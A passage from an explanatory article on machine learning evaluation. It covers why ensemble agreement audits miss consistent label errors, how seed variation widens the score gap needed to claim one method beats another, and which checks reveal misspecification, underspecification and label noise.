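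The researchers proved that, for sufficiently stable inputs, a small ensemble's score is unlikely to fall far below that of the whole collection. This guarantee is about consistency, and as they point out, models can agree and still all be wrong. Refitting a straight line to the parabola gives the same wrong line every time, so an audit would find perfect agreement. The ordinary pair of networks in the bird experiment probably agreed often too, since both did badly when a bird appeared against the wrong background.

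The audit catches some patterned label errors, but it works worst where annotators make the same mistake most consistently. If an ensemble has learned to give deer in tall grass a 60 per cent probability of "horse", the first part of the score is only 0.10, and the audit will probably send the photograph to an expert. If annotators make the mistake 95 per cent of the time, the first part of the score is 0.45 and the wrong answer passes as highly consistent. Adding more models trained on the same labels won't fix this.

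### Comparing two pipelines

Researchers often want to know whether one method is better than another, not just whether one finished model is. A lucky seed can then produce a false winner. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* adds this source of variation to the usual significance test. If methods A and B have scores with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ across $n$ test cases and a correlation of $r$ between them, the squared standard error of the gap becomes

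$$\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2r\,s_As_B}{n}+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2,$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations of the overall scores from seed to seed. A larger test shrinks the first term but leaves the others alone.

The paper takes $s=0.197$ and $r=0.67$ as typical for *segmentation*, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour and its score measures the overlap with an expert's outline. It sets the seed variation at 1 percentage point. With these values, the formula gives the following gaps, in points, before the chance that the apparent loser is really better falls below 5 per cent:

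| Test cases | Ignoring the seed | Including the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

The paper's own simulations, which also cover classification, lead to a similar rule. A gap should be above about 3 points to be convincing, and a 1-point gap is not enough however large the test is. For classifiers tested on fewer than 300 cases, even a 6-point lead leaves more than a 5 per cent chance of a false claim.

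These thresholds are probably too strict for large tests. The paper bases its estimate of 1 point on studies with at most 188 test cases, in which the spread between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. It acknowledges that the estimate may be too high for larger tests and calls for bigger experiments. Much of the spread may be sampling noise, which shrinks as the test grows. If the spread were 0.033 points, as Jordan estimated for his CIFAR-10 networks, the last row of the table would require a gap of about 0.08 points instead of 2.3.

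Training each method several times reduces the score gap needed to tell the methods apart. With a seed variation of 1 point and an unlimited test set, the required gap falls from 2.3 points with one seed per method to about 1.0 with five. A hospital choosing between two finished models can use the ordinary paired comparison, without the extra terms for seed variation, because the models' weights are fixed. But neither test would detect a difference that appears only in another hospital or in a small group of patients.

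### Matching the check to the cause

Engineers can detect some causes from data they already have. The straight line fitted to the parabola is too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle, and a plot of its errors against $x$ would show this. Random label errors show up when a second clerk independently enters the same forms. If each clerk is wrong on 10 per cent of them, their entries will differ on 18 per cent. Finding a mistake that both clerks share requires a different check, such as a laboratory test.

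| Cause | A check that can reveal it | A check that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Plot the errors against the inputs, or compare with a richer model class | Refit the same class with new seeds and look for disagreement |
| Underspecification | Vary the seed and data preparation, or train models to differ, then run a stress test | Compare held-out scores that tie |
| Random label noise | Have a second person independently relabel a random sample | Compare the order of the models on clean and noisy test labels |
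| Patterned label noise | Get correct labels, from a source without the same bias, for the kinds of input affected | Collect more labels from the same annotators, or count how many models trained on them agree |
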